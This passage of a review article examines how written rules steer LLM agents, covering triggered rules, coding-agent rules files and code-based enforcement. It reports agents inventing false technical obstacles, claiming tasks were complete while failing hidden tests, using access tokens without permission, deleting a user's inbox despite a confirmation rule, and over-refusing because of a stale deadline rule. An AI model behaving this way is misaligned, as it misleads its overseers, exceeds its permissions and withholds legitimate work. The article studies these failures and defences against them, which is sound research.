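where *v* is the enemy's speed and *T* is the time the soldiers need to get back. Here that gives 12 squares, twice the original guess. Vahdat and Vaezipoor choose the moment by working backwards from a recorded mistake. A model looks for the point at which knowing the rule would have prevented the error, and the system attaches the rule to that point.

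A trigger can also go stale, staying active after the threat has gone. To avoid losing track of hidden enemies, a designer might have the program remember each enemy's last known position. If an enemy soldier last seen six squares away then leaves unseen, the program still has it recorded there, and G2 keeps the army at home for the rest of the game. One remedy is to let a sighting expire after a few turns and then show a rule that calls for a scout.

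Sometimes the program detects the condition correctly, but the condition was a bad choice. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes code that monitors an agent's sequence of actions and adds a warning of 50 to 100 tokens when it detects a problem, such as 14 exploratory steps in a row without progress. The designers switched off one trigger, which was meant to end very long runs, when deployment data showed that 97.4% of tasks longer than 15 steps succeeded.

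*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured both the benefit of a timely instruction and the damage from a wrong one. The agents carried out project steps on request and had to avoid repeating finished steps or starting blocked ones. All the agents had the same task rules. Some also received an accurate checklist of every step's status on each turn, while others received a single line about the requested step, such as an instruction to execute it now or a notice that it was already done. With reasoning switched off, the open model Qwen3-235B completed 55% of ten-step projects without an error with the checklist and 84% with the single line. With reasoning on, the rates were closer, at 80% and 88%.

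The single line depended on a matcher, a model call that worked out which step the user meant. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the requests, the matcher's accuracy fell from 100% to about 97.6%. Each project ran for 44 turns, so at that rate about two in three would contain a matching mistake if errors were independent. With the single line, the agents obeyed confident instructions that were wrong, and the share of error-free projects fell from 92% to 58%. With the checklist, it fell only from 62% to 61%.

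The checklist also did better on *PM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether an agent remembers an intention while doing other work and acts on it only when the right cue or time arrives. Recognising those cues takes judgement about free text, so code triggers have the clearest advantage when the trigger is a number or status the game already records.

### Learned rules with triggers in a spacecraft game

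*GUIDE* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) used code triggers in Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight simulation game. The agent flies one spacecraft, the bandit, and tries to get close to a second, the lady, while staying away from a third, the guard. The craft keep moving while the model reasons, so it can't reason for long.

Each decision takes two model calls. The first reads the positions, velocities and active rules, and writes a short plan within a fixed token limit. The second turns the plan into a thrust direction and a burn time.

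A fixed, hand-written prompt contains general advice on avoiding the guard and steering towards the lady. The conditional rules are in a separate playbook that starts empty. Between batches of games, a stronger model studies selected episodes and adds, changes or removes rules. The system keeps several versions of the playbook and splits later games between versions that have scored well and versions it has rarely tried.

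A playbook rule has an identifier, a section such as guard avoidance, a type, and one to three sentences of instructions. The harness inserts the instructions only when all of the rule's conditions hold. These can include the time elapsed, the distance to the guard, whether the guard is approaching, the distance to the lady and the craft's speed. Other fields record the evidence: snapshots of the flight, an explanation of the failure, the episodes that shaped the rule and how often it has fired.

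One guard-avoidance rule applies after 35 seconds if the guard is within 220 metres and closing. It requires the bandit to stop forward pursuit and thrust only sideways or vertically until the guard is more than 220 metres away. The stronger model wrote it after a game in which the guard closed from 230 metres to 17 in 11.5 seconds while the bandit kept accelerating forward.

The conditions for showing the rule don't quite match the instructions. Once the evasion works and the guard stops getting closer, the rule disappears from the prompt, even if the guard is still only 100 metres away and the instructions call for more evasion. A separate threshold for removing the rule would fix this.

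Carrasco and colleagues scored each game by the closest approach to the lady, *d*(LB), and to the guard, *d*(BG), both in metres:

$$S = d_{\text{LB}}^{\,2} + \frac{10^6}{d_{\text{BG}} + 0.1}$$

Lower scores are better. Coming within 100 metres of the lady and 20 metres of the guard gives a score of about 59,800. If the guard gets within one metre, the score rises to about 919,000, so a few near-collisions can account for most of an average score.

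They tested four scenarios, with 20 runs per policy. The last column gives the result of a simple steering program without a language model.

| Scenario | Guard's behaviour | Score, no playbook | Score, best playbook | p-value | Score, simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG4 | Chases the bandit | 415,000 | 72,200 | 0.043 | 37,300 |
| LG5 | Switches between chasing and defending | 537,000 | 84,900 | 0.143 | 16,000 |
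| LG6 | Defends the lady | 22,800,000 | 50,700 | below 0.001 | 29,200,000 |
| LG7 | Defends the lady | 19,500,000 | 34,900 | below 0.001 | 16,200,000 |

The figures for LG4 and LG7 are swapped between the article's main tables and its supplement. The values above follow the main tables, which fit the article's statement that the gains were largest in LG6 and LG7. The formula also can't account for the whole score. In LG6, the average score without a playbook was 22.8 million, but the formula's second term never exceeds ten million and the reported distances could add at most 1.7 million.

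The playbook improved the average in all four scenarios, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The simple program still beat the playbook in LG4 and LG5, where chasing the lady directly works well. The large gains came against a defending guard, where the bandit has to break off and try again, and a rule tied to an event should help most in that situation.

More revision didn't reliably produce better rules. In LG6, the third version of the playbook averaged 50,700, but the fourth and fifth each averaged about 7.8 million. The 220-metre rule comes from that scenario's second version, which scored worse than the first. In LG5, the second version was the best, and the next three were all more than three times worse. Reporting the best of several versions also makes the method look better than it is, and the LG4 result would not be statistically significant after a standard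 correction for that choice.

The experiment shows that a playbook of conditional rules can help a fixed model. But the agents without a playbook lacked both the advice and the triggers, and Carrasco and colleagues leave testing their separate effects to future work.

### The same rules, always shown or shown on cue

No published experiment appears to have compared showing rules on every turn with showing the same rules only when code detects a game event. The closest test, in *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used office and coding agents. The researchers turned users' corrections into written rules, then gave agents either the whole set or only the rules relevant to the task. In a first test with six models and 29 checks, selecting the rules made no real difference. Agents complied in 55.0% of cases with all the rules, 54.0% with only the relevant ones and 31.6% with none.

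A larger test used three models on two benchmarks, with the same stored rules in both conditions. Selecting rules reduced the share of responses with a violation in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points, while task scores barely changed. The effect is small compared with the variation between simulated users. A model chose the rules at the start of each user turn, so neither test shows what a code trigger could do in the middle of a task. Zhou and colleagues also saw agents repeat a rule in their plans and then fail to follow it. Better triggers can't fix that, because they improve only the first factor in the compliance rate.

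Some of the gains are larger when code selects the rules, but other things change too. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) gave customer-service agents either a whole procedure in one prompt or only the current step, which a program chose from the results so far. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.564 with the whole procedure and 0.717 with one step at a time. The scores were almost equal when nothing went wrong in the conversation, at 0.871 and 0.873. The difference came from harder cases, such as a failed tool call, where the score rose from 0.511 to 0.857. The step-by-step agent also had access only to the tools for its current step, so it couldn't skip ahead.

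The library test has a similar problem, because the code handlers could also cancel wrong actions. The agent passed 82.5% of runs with short instructions, 99.8% with a long written procedure and 100% with the handlers. The handlers more clearly reduced the number of input tokens. Strands Agents measured an average of 3,346 with the handlers and 9,879 with the long procedure.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor cut the inserted text from 1,705 tokens to 159, while compliance rose from 55% to 95%. Their system also rewrote users' corrections as direct commands and resolved conflicts between them, and they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of triggering. Li and colleagues found that the *SkillCycle* router outperformed fixed general guidance by 0.78 to 2.87 points in all eight combinations of four models and two benchmarks. The router could also draw on special guidance for critical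 events, so agents using it may have seen different advice from those given the fixed guidance.

The evidence that showing rules selectively saves tokens is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves compliance, and the comparison that came closest to changing only which rules were shown found the smallest gains. *GUIDE* would be a good setting for settling whether selection improves compliance. Researchers could run one finished playbook twice from the same starting positions, once with each rule shown only when its condition is met and once with every rule always in the prompt. A third run could show neutral text whenever a rule would have appeared.

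## The case that rule lists cost more than they return

Sceptics accept that written rules change what an agent does, but doubt that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They argue that a rule list does little to improve an agent's results, that its rules sometimes contradict one another, that agents stop following them as a session goes on, and that nobody deletes rules that have become useless.

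Nearly all the evidence comes from coding agents, because developers now write rules for them on a large scale. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active software projects.

### A small gain and a higher bill

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had committed a rules file. Each agent attempted every task once without a file, once with the developers' file and once with one generated by a coding agent. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from popular projects that had no such files, with and without a generated one. A task counted as solved if the agent's changes passed all the tests.

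| Rules file | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 300, popular projects | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated | 138, little-known projects | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers' own | 138, little-known projects | +2.4% | 0.21 | +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). *SkillsBench* similarly found that agents did worse when they wrote their own skills.

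The files changed what the agents did. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. Agents given a file also ran more tests and read more files, so they needed more steps. But the project overviews in many of the files did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

A 20% increase in cost may still be a good deal. Let Δ*p* be the change in the probability of success, *V* the value of a success and Δ*c* the extra cost per task. The rules pay for themselves when

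$$\Delta p \cdot V > \Delta c$$

The developers' files added between 1 and 16 cents to the cost of each task, depending on the agent. If a solved task is worth $10, a gain of 1.6 percentage points in the share of tasks solved covers even the largest increase. But it is unclear whether the measured gain of 2.4% is real. Its p-value of 0.21 implies a margin of error of nearly 4% either way, so the files may have helped noticeably or done slight harm.

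Many rules also have a purpose other than passing tests. A developer who wants agents to use uv is better off when they do, even if the tests would pass either way. A rule against deleting customer data has value only if the agent would otherwise have deleted some, and none of these tasks measured whether it would have.

Rules don't always cost much, either. For Claude Code, Dhuri's rules file added about 3 cents to a three-step job that cost 78 cents, and the neutral file added about as much. But Codex CLI used about 24,300 more tokens per job with the rules than with the neutral text. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Lulla and colleagues, who found that agents with an AGENTS.md file ran for 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens.

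GPT-5.2 produced about 20% more reasoning tokens when it had the developers' files. In a real-time game such as the one in *GUIDE*, extra reasoning can make the agent miss its chance to act.

### Expert rules and random rules

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is more awkward for rule-writing experts. The researchers collected 679 rules files from GitHub and ran Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6, on 58 bug-fixing tasks that it had solved on some attempts and failed on others. The agent attempted each task once with every rule set.

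| Rules in the file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Hand-written best practice | 63.8% |
| Three random files from GitHub | 63.8% |
| Popular files | 60.3% |
| Popular files with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Files for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Files for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| CLAUDE.md files in their original format | 56.9% |

Random rules files did as well as the best-practice list, and rules for the wrong kind of programming did slightly better than rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any text resembling instructions makes the model work more carefully, almost regardless of its content. If they are right, a rules file that an expert spends a day refining would work about as well as one copied from somebody else.

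But it isn't clear that the rules helped at all. No single rule set differed significantly from the baseline. The researchers rely on the fact that all seven beat it, which would be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. But all seven use the same baseline run, so one unlucky run would make every rule set look good. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent without rules solved an average of 60.3% over three runs. The seven rule sets in the table averaged 59.6%.

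So the experiment is not a good reason to paste in random rules. It is some evidence against the hand-written list, which did no better than other people's lists, although with 58 tasks the researchers could detect only differences of about 15 points or more.

The hand-written list also contained little expertise. Its 18 rules included advice to understand the issue before fixing it, choose meaningful names and keep functions short, all of which a strong coding model has already learned. The researchers deliberately left out project-specific rules, which made up 64.9% of the 25,532 they had collected and are the most likely to contain information the model lacks.

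Rules of that kind can have a very large effect. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), two models extended a program whose six existing endpoints (the addresses at which it answers requests) all used one design, while the experimenters wanted another. Without guidance, none of 60 trials produced working code in the wanted design. With a written rule, 59 did, and with a code example but no rule, 38 did.

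An expert's rule is therefore most useful when it supplies a fact or a choice that the model lacks. In the invented strategy game, a capable model doesn't need a rule explaining that workers bring in gold, but someone who has played the game has to tell it that eight workers is a good number.

Zhang and colleagues also found that prohibitions did better than positive instructions. Starting from the list of 18 rules, they removed one at a time and reran 35 tasks. Removing any one of three rules, all prohibitions, lowered the success rate by more than 5 percentage points. Removing any one of four others, all positive instructions such as to handle edge cases, raised it by more than 5 points. The remaining 11 made little difference. The largest effect came from removing a ban on reorganising unrelated code, which lowered the success rate by 20 points, or seven tasks.

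A plausible explanation is that a prohibition matters only when the agent is about to break it, while a positive instruction creates work on every task. But the pattern is fragile and disappears if the cut-off is 10 points instead of 5. Also, the ban on installing new packages, one of the three helpful rules, was among the most harmful when the researchers tested each rule alone. With that ban as its only rule, the agent failed four of 17 tasks that it normally solved. It would probably have failed about two of them even without a rule.

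Bug-fixing tasks also reward small changes, so rules against extra work suit them. In a strategy game, however, an agent can obey every prohibition on the checklist and still lose because it never trained an army.

### Rules that conflict

Codex CLI dropped about 31 points under Dhuri's rules file because two of the rules conflicted. One required any operation that a client might repeat, such as a payment, to check an idempotency key, which is a label the client sends with a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The other required the agent to implement exactly what the task asked and nothing else.

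The tasks didn't mention keys, but Codex CLI required them anyway in six of 12 projects. Its score fell in all six because the hidden tests never send a key. Its own tests passed, and in 11 of its 36 steps it reported the task complete while failing more than half of the hidden tests. The other three agents worked with the same file, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The average drop was 7.7 points across all four agents, but only 1.3 without Codex CLI.

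Defenders of rules can fairly blame the wording. A third rule required the agent to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, so Codex CLI's decision to add the keys was defensible. A line giving the task's stated requirements priority over general rules would probably have prevented the problem. But someone has to notice a conflict before writing that line, and Dhuri, who wrote both the rules and the tests, had not planned this one.

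Spotting conflicts gets harder as the list grows. A list of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for the six-rule checklist and 435 for the 30 rules at the simulated checkpoint. Most pairs are harmless because the two rules never apply together or because some action satisfies both. Let *A*ᵣ(*s*) be the set of actions that obey rule *r* in state *s*. The rules truly conflict when no action obeys all those that apply:

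$$\bigcap_{r \,:\, \alpha_r(s)=1} A_r(s) = \varnothing$$

Showing rules only when their triggers hold doesn't resolve conflicts between rules, because conflicting rules are active at the same time. Priorities do resolve them if the author ranks the rules sensibly, but many authors don't. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) lists conflicting instructions among six recurring faults in rules files in its review of earlier research.

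Dhuri's study measured the cost of a rules file much better than its benefit. Automatic checkers flagged 31 possible bugs in the agents' code, but all 31 were false alarms, so no group had any real bugs of those kinds for the rules to prevent.

The security tests were also too small. Three of the agents faced four temptations: a forbidden route to finish a blocked job, a destructive shortcut, a malicious instruction hidden in the material they read, and a suspicious software package. Each temptation had 15 runs per group, below the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set in advance for a verdict. With the external check in place, agents tried to make a forbidden request in three of 45 runs without the file and two of 45 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, a coding agent running a DeepSeek model.

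One result from those tests favours the rules. Some projects contained an access token that the agent had no permission to use. OpenCode used the token in all five runs without a file, in four of five with the neutral file, and in none with the rules file. In one of the rules-file runs, however, it tried to use an administrator's token and the external check blocked it. Five runs per group are too few to be conclusive, but people write rules to prevent this sort of behaviour.

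When no answer satisfies every rule, an agent may invent a way out. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) built banking assistants on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the main experiments, the rules required the assistant to help a customer who wanted billing details, but the program never let the assistant open them. A second model played the customer, who grew increasingly frustrated. The researchers then blocked honest replies one at a time, for instance by forbidding the assistant to step out of its role or cite bank policy.

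In six of eight 60-turn sessions with some or all of the honest replies closed off, the assistant invented technical obstacles. In one case it blamed a slow hand-off to a billing module that did not appear in its prompt. Those six sessions each had between one and 30 turns with an invention. In 360 turns at the four mildest settings, where every honest reply remained open, it invented nothing. It still broke rules at those settings, disclosing data 62 times and dropping its assigned role 26 times.

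These figures don't measure how often an ordinary agent would make things up. The researchers deliberately removed every escape, some of their prompts hinted at fabrication, and the strictest prompts contained fragments of error messages for the model to complete. They also tested only one model. In practice, a rule should include a safe alternative that gives the agent an honest way out. An office agent could report which rules conflict and stop. In the invented game, the agent could end its turn without giving an order.

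### Rules that fade

An agent can stop following a rule partway through a session even when the rule is useful and free of conflicts. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code to find out what makes agents stop following their instructions. The test rule, which was easy to follow and check, required every new or changed function to begin with a particular comment. In sessions without a rules file, the agent never wrote the comment.

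McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule within it, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the rule. None of these made a detectable difference. An effect of 15 percentage points would almost certainly have shown up in the experiment, but smaller ones might not have.

This weakens part of the sceptics' case, since it suggests that a long file or a contradiction does not always hurt. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues gave their agent between 0 and 50 rules, its success rate stayed between 59% and 67%. Still, a rule about a comment is very easy to follow, and a crowded prompt may reduce compliance more when the rules are harder.

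Compliance did change as a session went on. Each additional function that the agent wrote went with 5.6% lower odds of compliance, so that after *k* more functions

$$\text{odds}_k = \text{odds}_0 \times 0.944^{\,k}$$

Suppose an agent follows the rule 90% of the time at first, or odds of 9 to 1. Twelve functions later, the odds have halved to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The actual decline was less smooth than the formula, with much of it coming within the first three or four functions. McMillan could detect the decline in only two of the three tasks that involved many functions.

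McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so a new experiment should test for it. The order of the work might also explain the decline, if the functions an agent writes late in a task differ from those it writes early. Dhuri looked for a similar decline over three steps and couldn't confirm one.

In real projects, agents also seem to ignore some rules from the start, which a reminder late in the session won't fix. Voria and colleagues took 621 versions of rules files, turned their instructions into scripts that check for compliance, and ran the scripts on 6,541 sets of changes that agents had made in 268 projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and others they essentially never followed.

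The high compliance with other rules doesn't prove that the files worked, either, because the agents may have done the same things without them. Voria and colleagues had no comparison group without a rules file.

Sometimes a rule disappears from the prompt. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, said that an agent built with OpenClaw had deleted the emails in her inbox, although she had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same set-up had worked in a test inbox for weeks, but in the real one the agent "lost her original instruction". Yue recalls in her post, reproduced in Willison (2026), that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and ran to the computer to shut it down.

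The likely cause was context compaction, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a long session reaches the limit, the harness compresses the earlier part. Yue's instruction was apparently lost in the compression. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

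One incident can't show how often agents lose rules this way, and the cause is fairly easy to remove. If the harness stores the rules outside the compressed history and adds them to every prompt, compression can't delete them. Conditional activation protects a rule in the same way while its trigger holds. Instructions a user gives in conversation are harder to protect because the harness first has to recognise them as rules.

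### Rules that outlive their purpose

People often add a rule after something has gone wrong. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey in which 78% of 99 practitioners had modified rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition. Some systems automate this process. *AgentGuard* (2026), for example, drew 15 guardrails from 461 recorded failures. People pay less attention to deleting rules. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites Chakrabarti's study of 1,867 projects, in which rules files grew by 226% on average over their lifetimes and older instructions were less likely to disappear.

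Hassanzadeh Aliabadi observed this growth in a personal collection of notes and scripts that three agent tools edited every day. In about six weeks, the total rule text grew from 4,921 words to 15,122, even though a clear-out midway removed about a third of it. A size limit on the main file mostly moved rules into other files.

To test whether old fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures and ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times with each fix and three times without it. The agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those the failure did not occur even without the fix. Only one of those three cases tested the removal of a written rule, because the other two fixes were code checks. In that case, an agent had once quoted a decision that a later log entry reversed, and the new model read the latest entry first without the rule.

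Three clean runs are also weak evidence that a failure has gone away. An agent that makes a mistake in 60% of runs will still avoid it three times in a row about 6% of the time.

Another rule, meant to stop agents from overestimating how long quick jobs take, did nothing even for an older model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates at least twice as long as they should have been in two of three runs without the rule and two of three with it.

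Sonnet 5.5 declined that task in all six runs because of a different rule, which told agents to put off inessential work when a deadline was close. The recreated files contained the deadlines from the time of the original failure, but the agent read the current date from the computer, so the deadlines looked imminent. This was an accident of the experiment, but the same over-refusal could happen in any project where nobody updates the facts that determine when a rule applies.

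An outdated rule does more damage when agents obey it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the rules file required one convention while the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex CLI added a feature to each. Without further guidance, 90.1% of their choices followed the outdated file. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instructions giving the existing code precedence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the test pass rate from 89.4% to 100%.

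Xu and Wu's sentence is a good fix only if the code is right and the file is wrong. *Precedent or Intent?* set up almost the same disagreement, but there the rule described the design the developers wanted, and the existing code followed the one they wanted to move away from. Xu and Wu's sentence would probably have made those agents choose the wrong design. Agents obeyed written rules in both experiments, but whether that counts as a success depends on which source is out of date, and an agent often can't tell.

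Rules would be easier to judge if they came with reasons. In Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of instructions gave no reason, and only 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence for any of their instructions. A later maintainer who finds an unexplained rule risks either keeping a useless rule or deleting one that prevents a serious failure. However, 81.8% of the projects had edited their instructions after creating them, so most developers don't simply abandon these files.

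Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model version prompted each rule and setting a date to retest the rule. A game developer could save the position where the agent went wrong, then replay it with and without the rule whenever the model or the game changes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

A useful test for a rare failure takes more runs than that. If an agent makes a mistake with probability *p* per run, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

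$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

For a mistake that happens once in 100 runs, this gives 299 runs, or about $35 at the same price per run. That is cheap for a rule that protects a customer database, but a developer with 30 such rules would pay more than $1,000 every time the model changed.

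## The case for enforcing rules in code outside the model

Even 299 runs without a violation can't prove that an agent will never break a rule. Supporters of external checks argue that when a single violation is unacceptable, preventing it should not depend on the model. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule in a prompt a "Pretty Please" request and advises against relying on prompts for rules that code could enforce.

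### How small error rates add up

If an agent breaks a rule with probability *p* on each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* decisions is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each decision, and decisions are independent, it has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 100 decisions and about an 87% chance in 200. To keep the chance of any violation over 200 decisions below 1%, its violation rate would have to be no more than about 1 in 20,000. The risk also grows with the number of rules. An agent that follows each of ten rules 95% of the time follows all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), if violations of different rules are independent.

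The 87% and 60% figures are only illustrative, because they assume that violations are independent, and a model that misreads a rule once will probably misread it again in the same game. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on every decision in 1% of its games and never in the others. It still breaks the rule on an average of 1% of decisions, but only 1% of its games contain a violation. The agent with ten rules could follow all of them anywhere from 50% of the time, if its violations never coincide, to 95%, if they always do.

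Measured rates at which agents break the rules in their prompts can be much higher than 1%. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) put an airline's written policy in the system prompt of a customer-service agent built on an open model with 26 billion parameters. Of the agent's calls that changed a record, 66.3% broke the policy, and 36.8% did under a looser reading of the clause on customer confirmation. Stronger models break the rules less often, but they do still break them. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent without the policy made forbidden calls in over 98% of the episodes designed to provoke them. Claude Sonnet 5, with the policy in its prompt, made them in 14.8% of episodes in one group of test domains and 13.2% in another.

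### From the model's answer to a legal move

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, built a nine-player version of Werewolf that shows how an external check works. The players are three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a hunter and a witch, who can save or poison someone at night. After a model answers, the program takes these steps:

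1. A parser extracts the intended action from the answer.
2. A canonicaliser puts the action into a standard form. It removes or rejects text that should not enter the game, such as private reasoning or a remark about being an AI.
3. A rule validator checks whether the action is legal for that role in that phase of the game.
4. If parsing or validation fails, a fallback policy chooses a safe legal action where possible, and the program records the failure.

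Suppose the model playing a villager outputs a request to check player 3's role. The parser reads this as a check on player 3, and the canonicaliser accepts it because checking is a standard action. The validator rejects it because only the seer can check. The fallback might then skip the turn.

Let *c*(*ŝ*, *a*) be 1 if the validator allows action *a* given the program's record of the state, and 0 otherwise, and let *f*(*ŝ*) be the fallback action. If an unreadable answer counts as a rejected action, the probability that the game carries out action *a* is

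$$\pi_{\text{exec}}(a \mid s, P) = \pi(a \mid s, P)\, c(\hat{s}, a) + \mathbf{1}[a = f(\hat{s})] \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s, P)\,\bigl(1 - c(\hat{s}, a')\bigr)$$

The sum transfers the probability of all rejected actions to the fallback. If the validator rejects every forbidden action and the fallback is legal, the probability of a forbidden action is zero, whatever the model writes. The prompt still affects how often the fallback replaces the model's action.

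In 200 games with 11,724 decisions, the program used the fallback 28 times (0.24%). Without the validator, those 28 answers could have disrupted up to 14% of the games. The fallback can also affect who wins. Gao and colleagues point out that a witch whose action fails may lose the turn, while the other werewolves can make up for one werewolf's failed choice.

The validator doesn't stop moves that are legal but harmful. In one set of 200 games, the witch used poison 29 times, 22 of them on players on her own side. In a matching set, a program added estimates of each player's role to the prompts, and four of the witch's 11 poisonings were of players on her own side. The numbers are small, and Gao and colleagues don't claim to know what caused the improvement. But the validator was the same in both sets, so it can't explain the difference.

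### A language for writing checks

To block an unsafe action, somebody first has to define it precisely. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, created a small programming language for this purpose. Each rule names a trigger, which is the event that makes the program consult the rule, then one or more predicates to test, and finally an enforcement, which the program carries out if all the predicates are true. Rule G4 of the invented game, which bans attacks on the enemy base with fewer than ten soldiers, would look roughly like this:

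```
rule @no_early_attack
trigger attack_enemy_base
check
    soldiers_fewer_than(10)
    !base_just_seen_undefended
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the second predicate encodes the rule's exception. The program can stop the agent, ask the user for permission, carry out a fixed action or ask the model to reconsider. Asking the model to reconsider gives no guarantee, because the model makes the decision again.

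In one test, a user tells a household robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The robot finds and fills the mug, picks it up and finds the laptop. Just before the robot pours, the program checks a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The laptop isn't on the list, so the program stops the robot.

Wang and colleagues tested rules that they wrote by hand and rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model since superseded.

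| Agent | Test cases | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 750 risky instructions | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run | Caught 87.26% of risky code |
| Household robot | 250 hazardous tasks | No hazardous task succeeded | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
| Self-driving car | 8 traffic-law scenarios | Prevented all 8 violations | Prevented 5 |

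Precision is the share of flagged actions that were really hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous actions that the rules flagged. (The article also gives 95.56% as the share of hazardous cases stopped, which conflicts with that recall.)

The hand-written rules did well, but Wang and colleagues wrote them from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the rules could do worse on unfamiliar hazards. The effect on safe tasks matters too, because a program that blocked everything would prevent every hazard. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. For the coding agent, human reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run.

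Evaluating the predicates took one to three milliseconds on average, while a robot task took about ten seconds and a coding task about 25.

### Turning a rules file into checks

Someone still has to write rules in the new language. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) instead generates checks from the rules files that coding agents already use. The system splits a file into individual rules and records the headings above each one. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to tests of the backend. A language model then rewrites each rule to make sense on its own and assigns it to one of four types, and a coding agent writes the check.

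| Type | Example of a rule | How the system checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never compile with a certain command | A wrapper inspects each command before it runs and can block it |
| Code style | Avoid a certain way of writing functions | A parser searches the code for the forbidden pattern |
| Project structure | The user interface must not import code from the database layer | A program maps which files import which and looks for forbidden links |
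| Design principles | Do not use another component's storage keys | A language model reviews the change and can only issue a warning |

When a check fails, the agent receives the rule and the details of the violation, and can correct its work.

Sharma tested the system on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, using an agent built on GPT-5.2. A model had written the rules files from the projects' existing documentation and settings. All the agents had the rules in their prompts. One group got no other help, another got comments from a critic (Claude Opus 4.5), and a third got feedback from the checks. The last two groups had up to five rounds of corrections.

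| Condition | Final changes with no violation | Bugs fixed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| Rules and a model critic | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
| Rules and ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

The checks eliminated violations of command and structure rules, leaving only violations of rules about the code itself. However, the 88.3% score overstates how well the agents followed the developers' intentions, because the same checks both gave the agents feedback and scored them. People who reviewed 384 of the violations that the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code agreed with only 82.81%, so about one in six was a false alarm.

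Sharma also had the critic review the final changes against the rules file. It found no problem in 30.1% of the changes made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with the prompt alone, which is almost no difference. The critic is an imperfect judge, because it may have flagged matters of style that the checks ignore, and its advice did not help agents fix more bugs.

The bug-fixing result depends less on the checks, because the projects' own tests determined whether a bug was fixed. ContextCov's agents fixed 13 more bugs than the agents with the prompt alone (p = 0.031), although the difference would not be significant after a standard correction for the study's three comparisons. The experiment gives no sign that strict checks made the agents worse at fixing bugs. It can't show how much the written rules contributed to the 67.0%, because every group had them.

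### Vague rules and rigid checks

Sharma's system interprets ambiguous rules strictly. Given the rule "use pnpm", it blocks three competing package managers throughout the project, although a person can usually tell where the rule applies. Sharma defends this choice by arguing that developers can correct a false alarm by making the rule more precise, but may never notice a violation that gets through.

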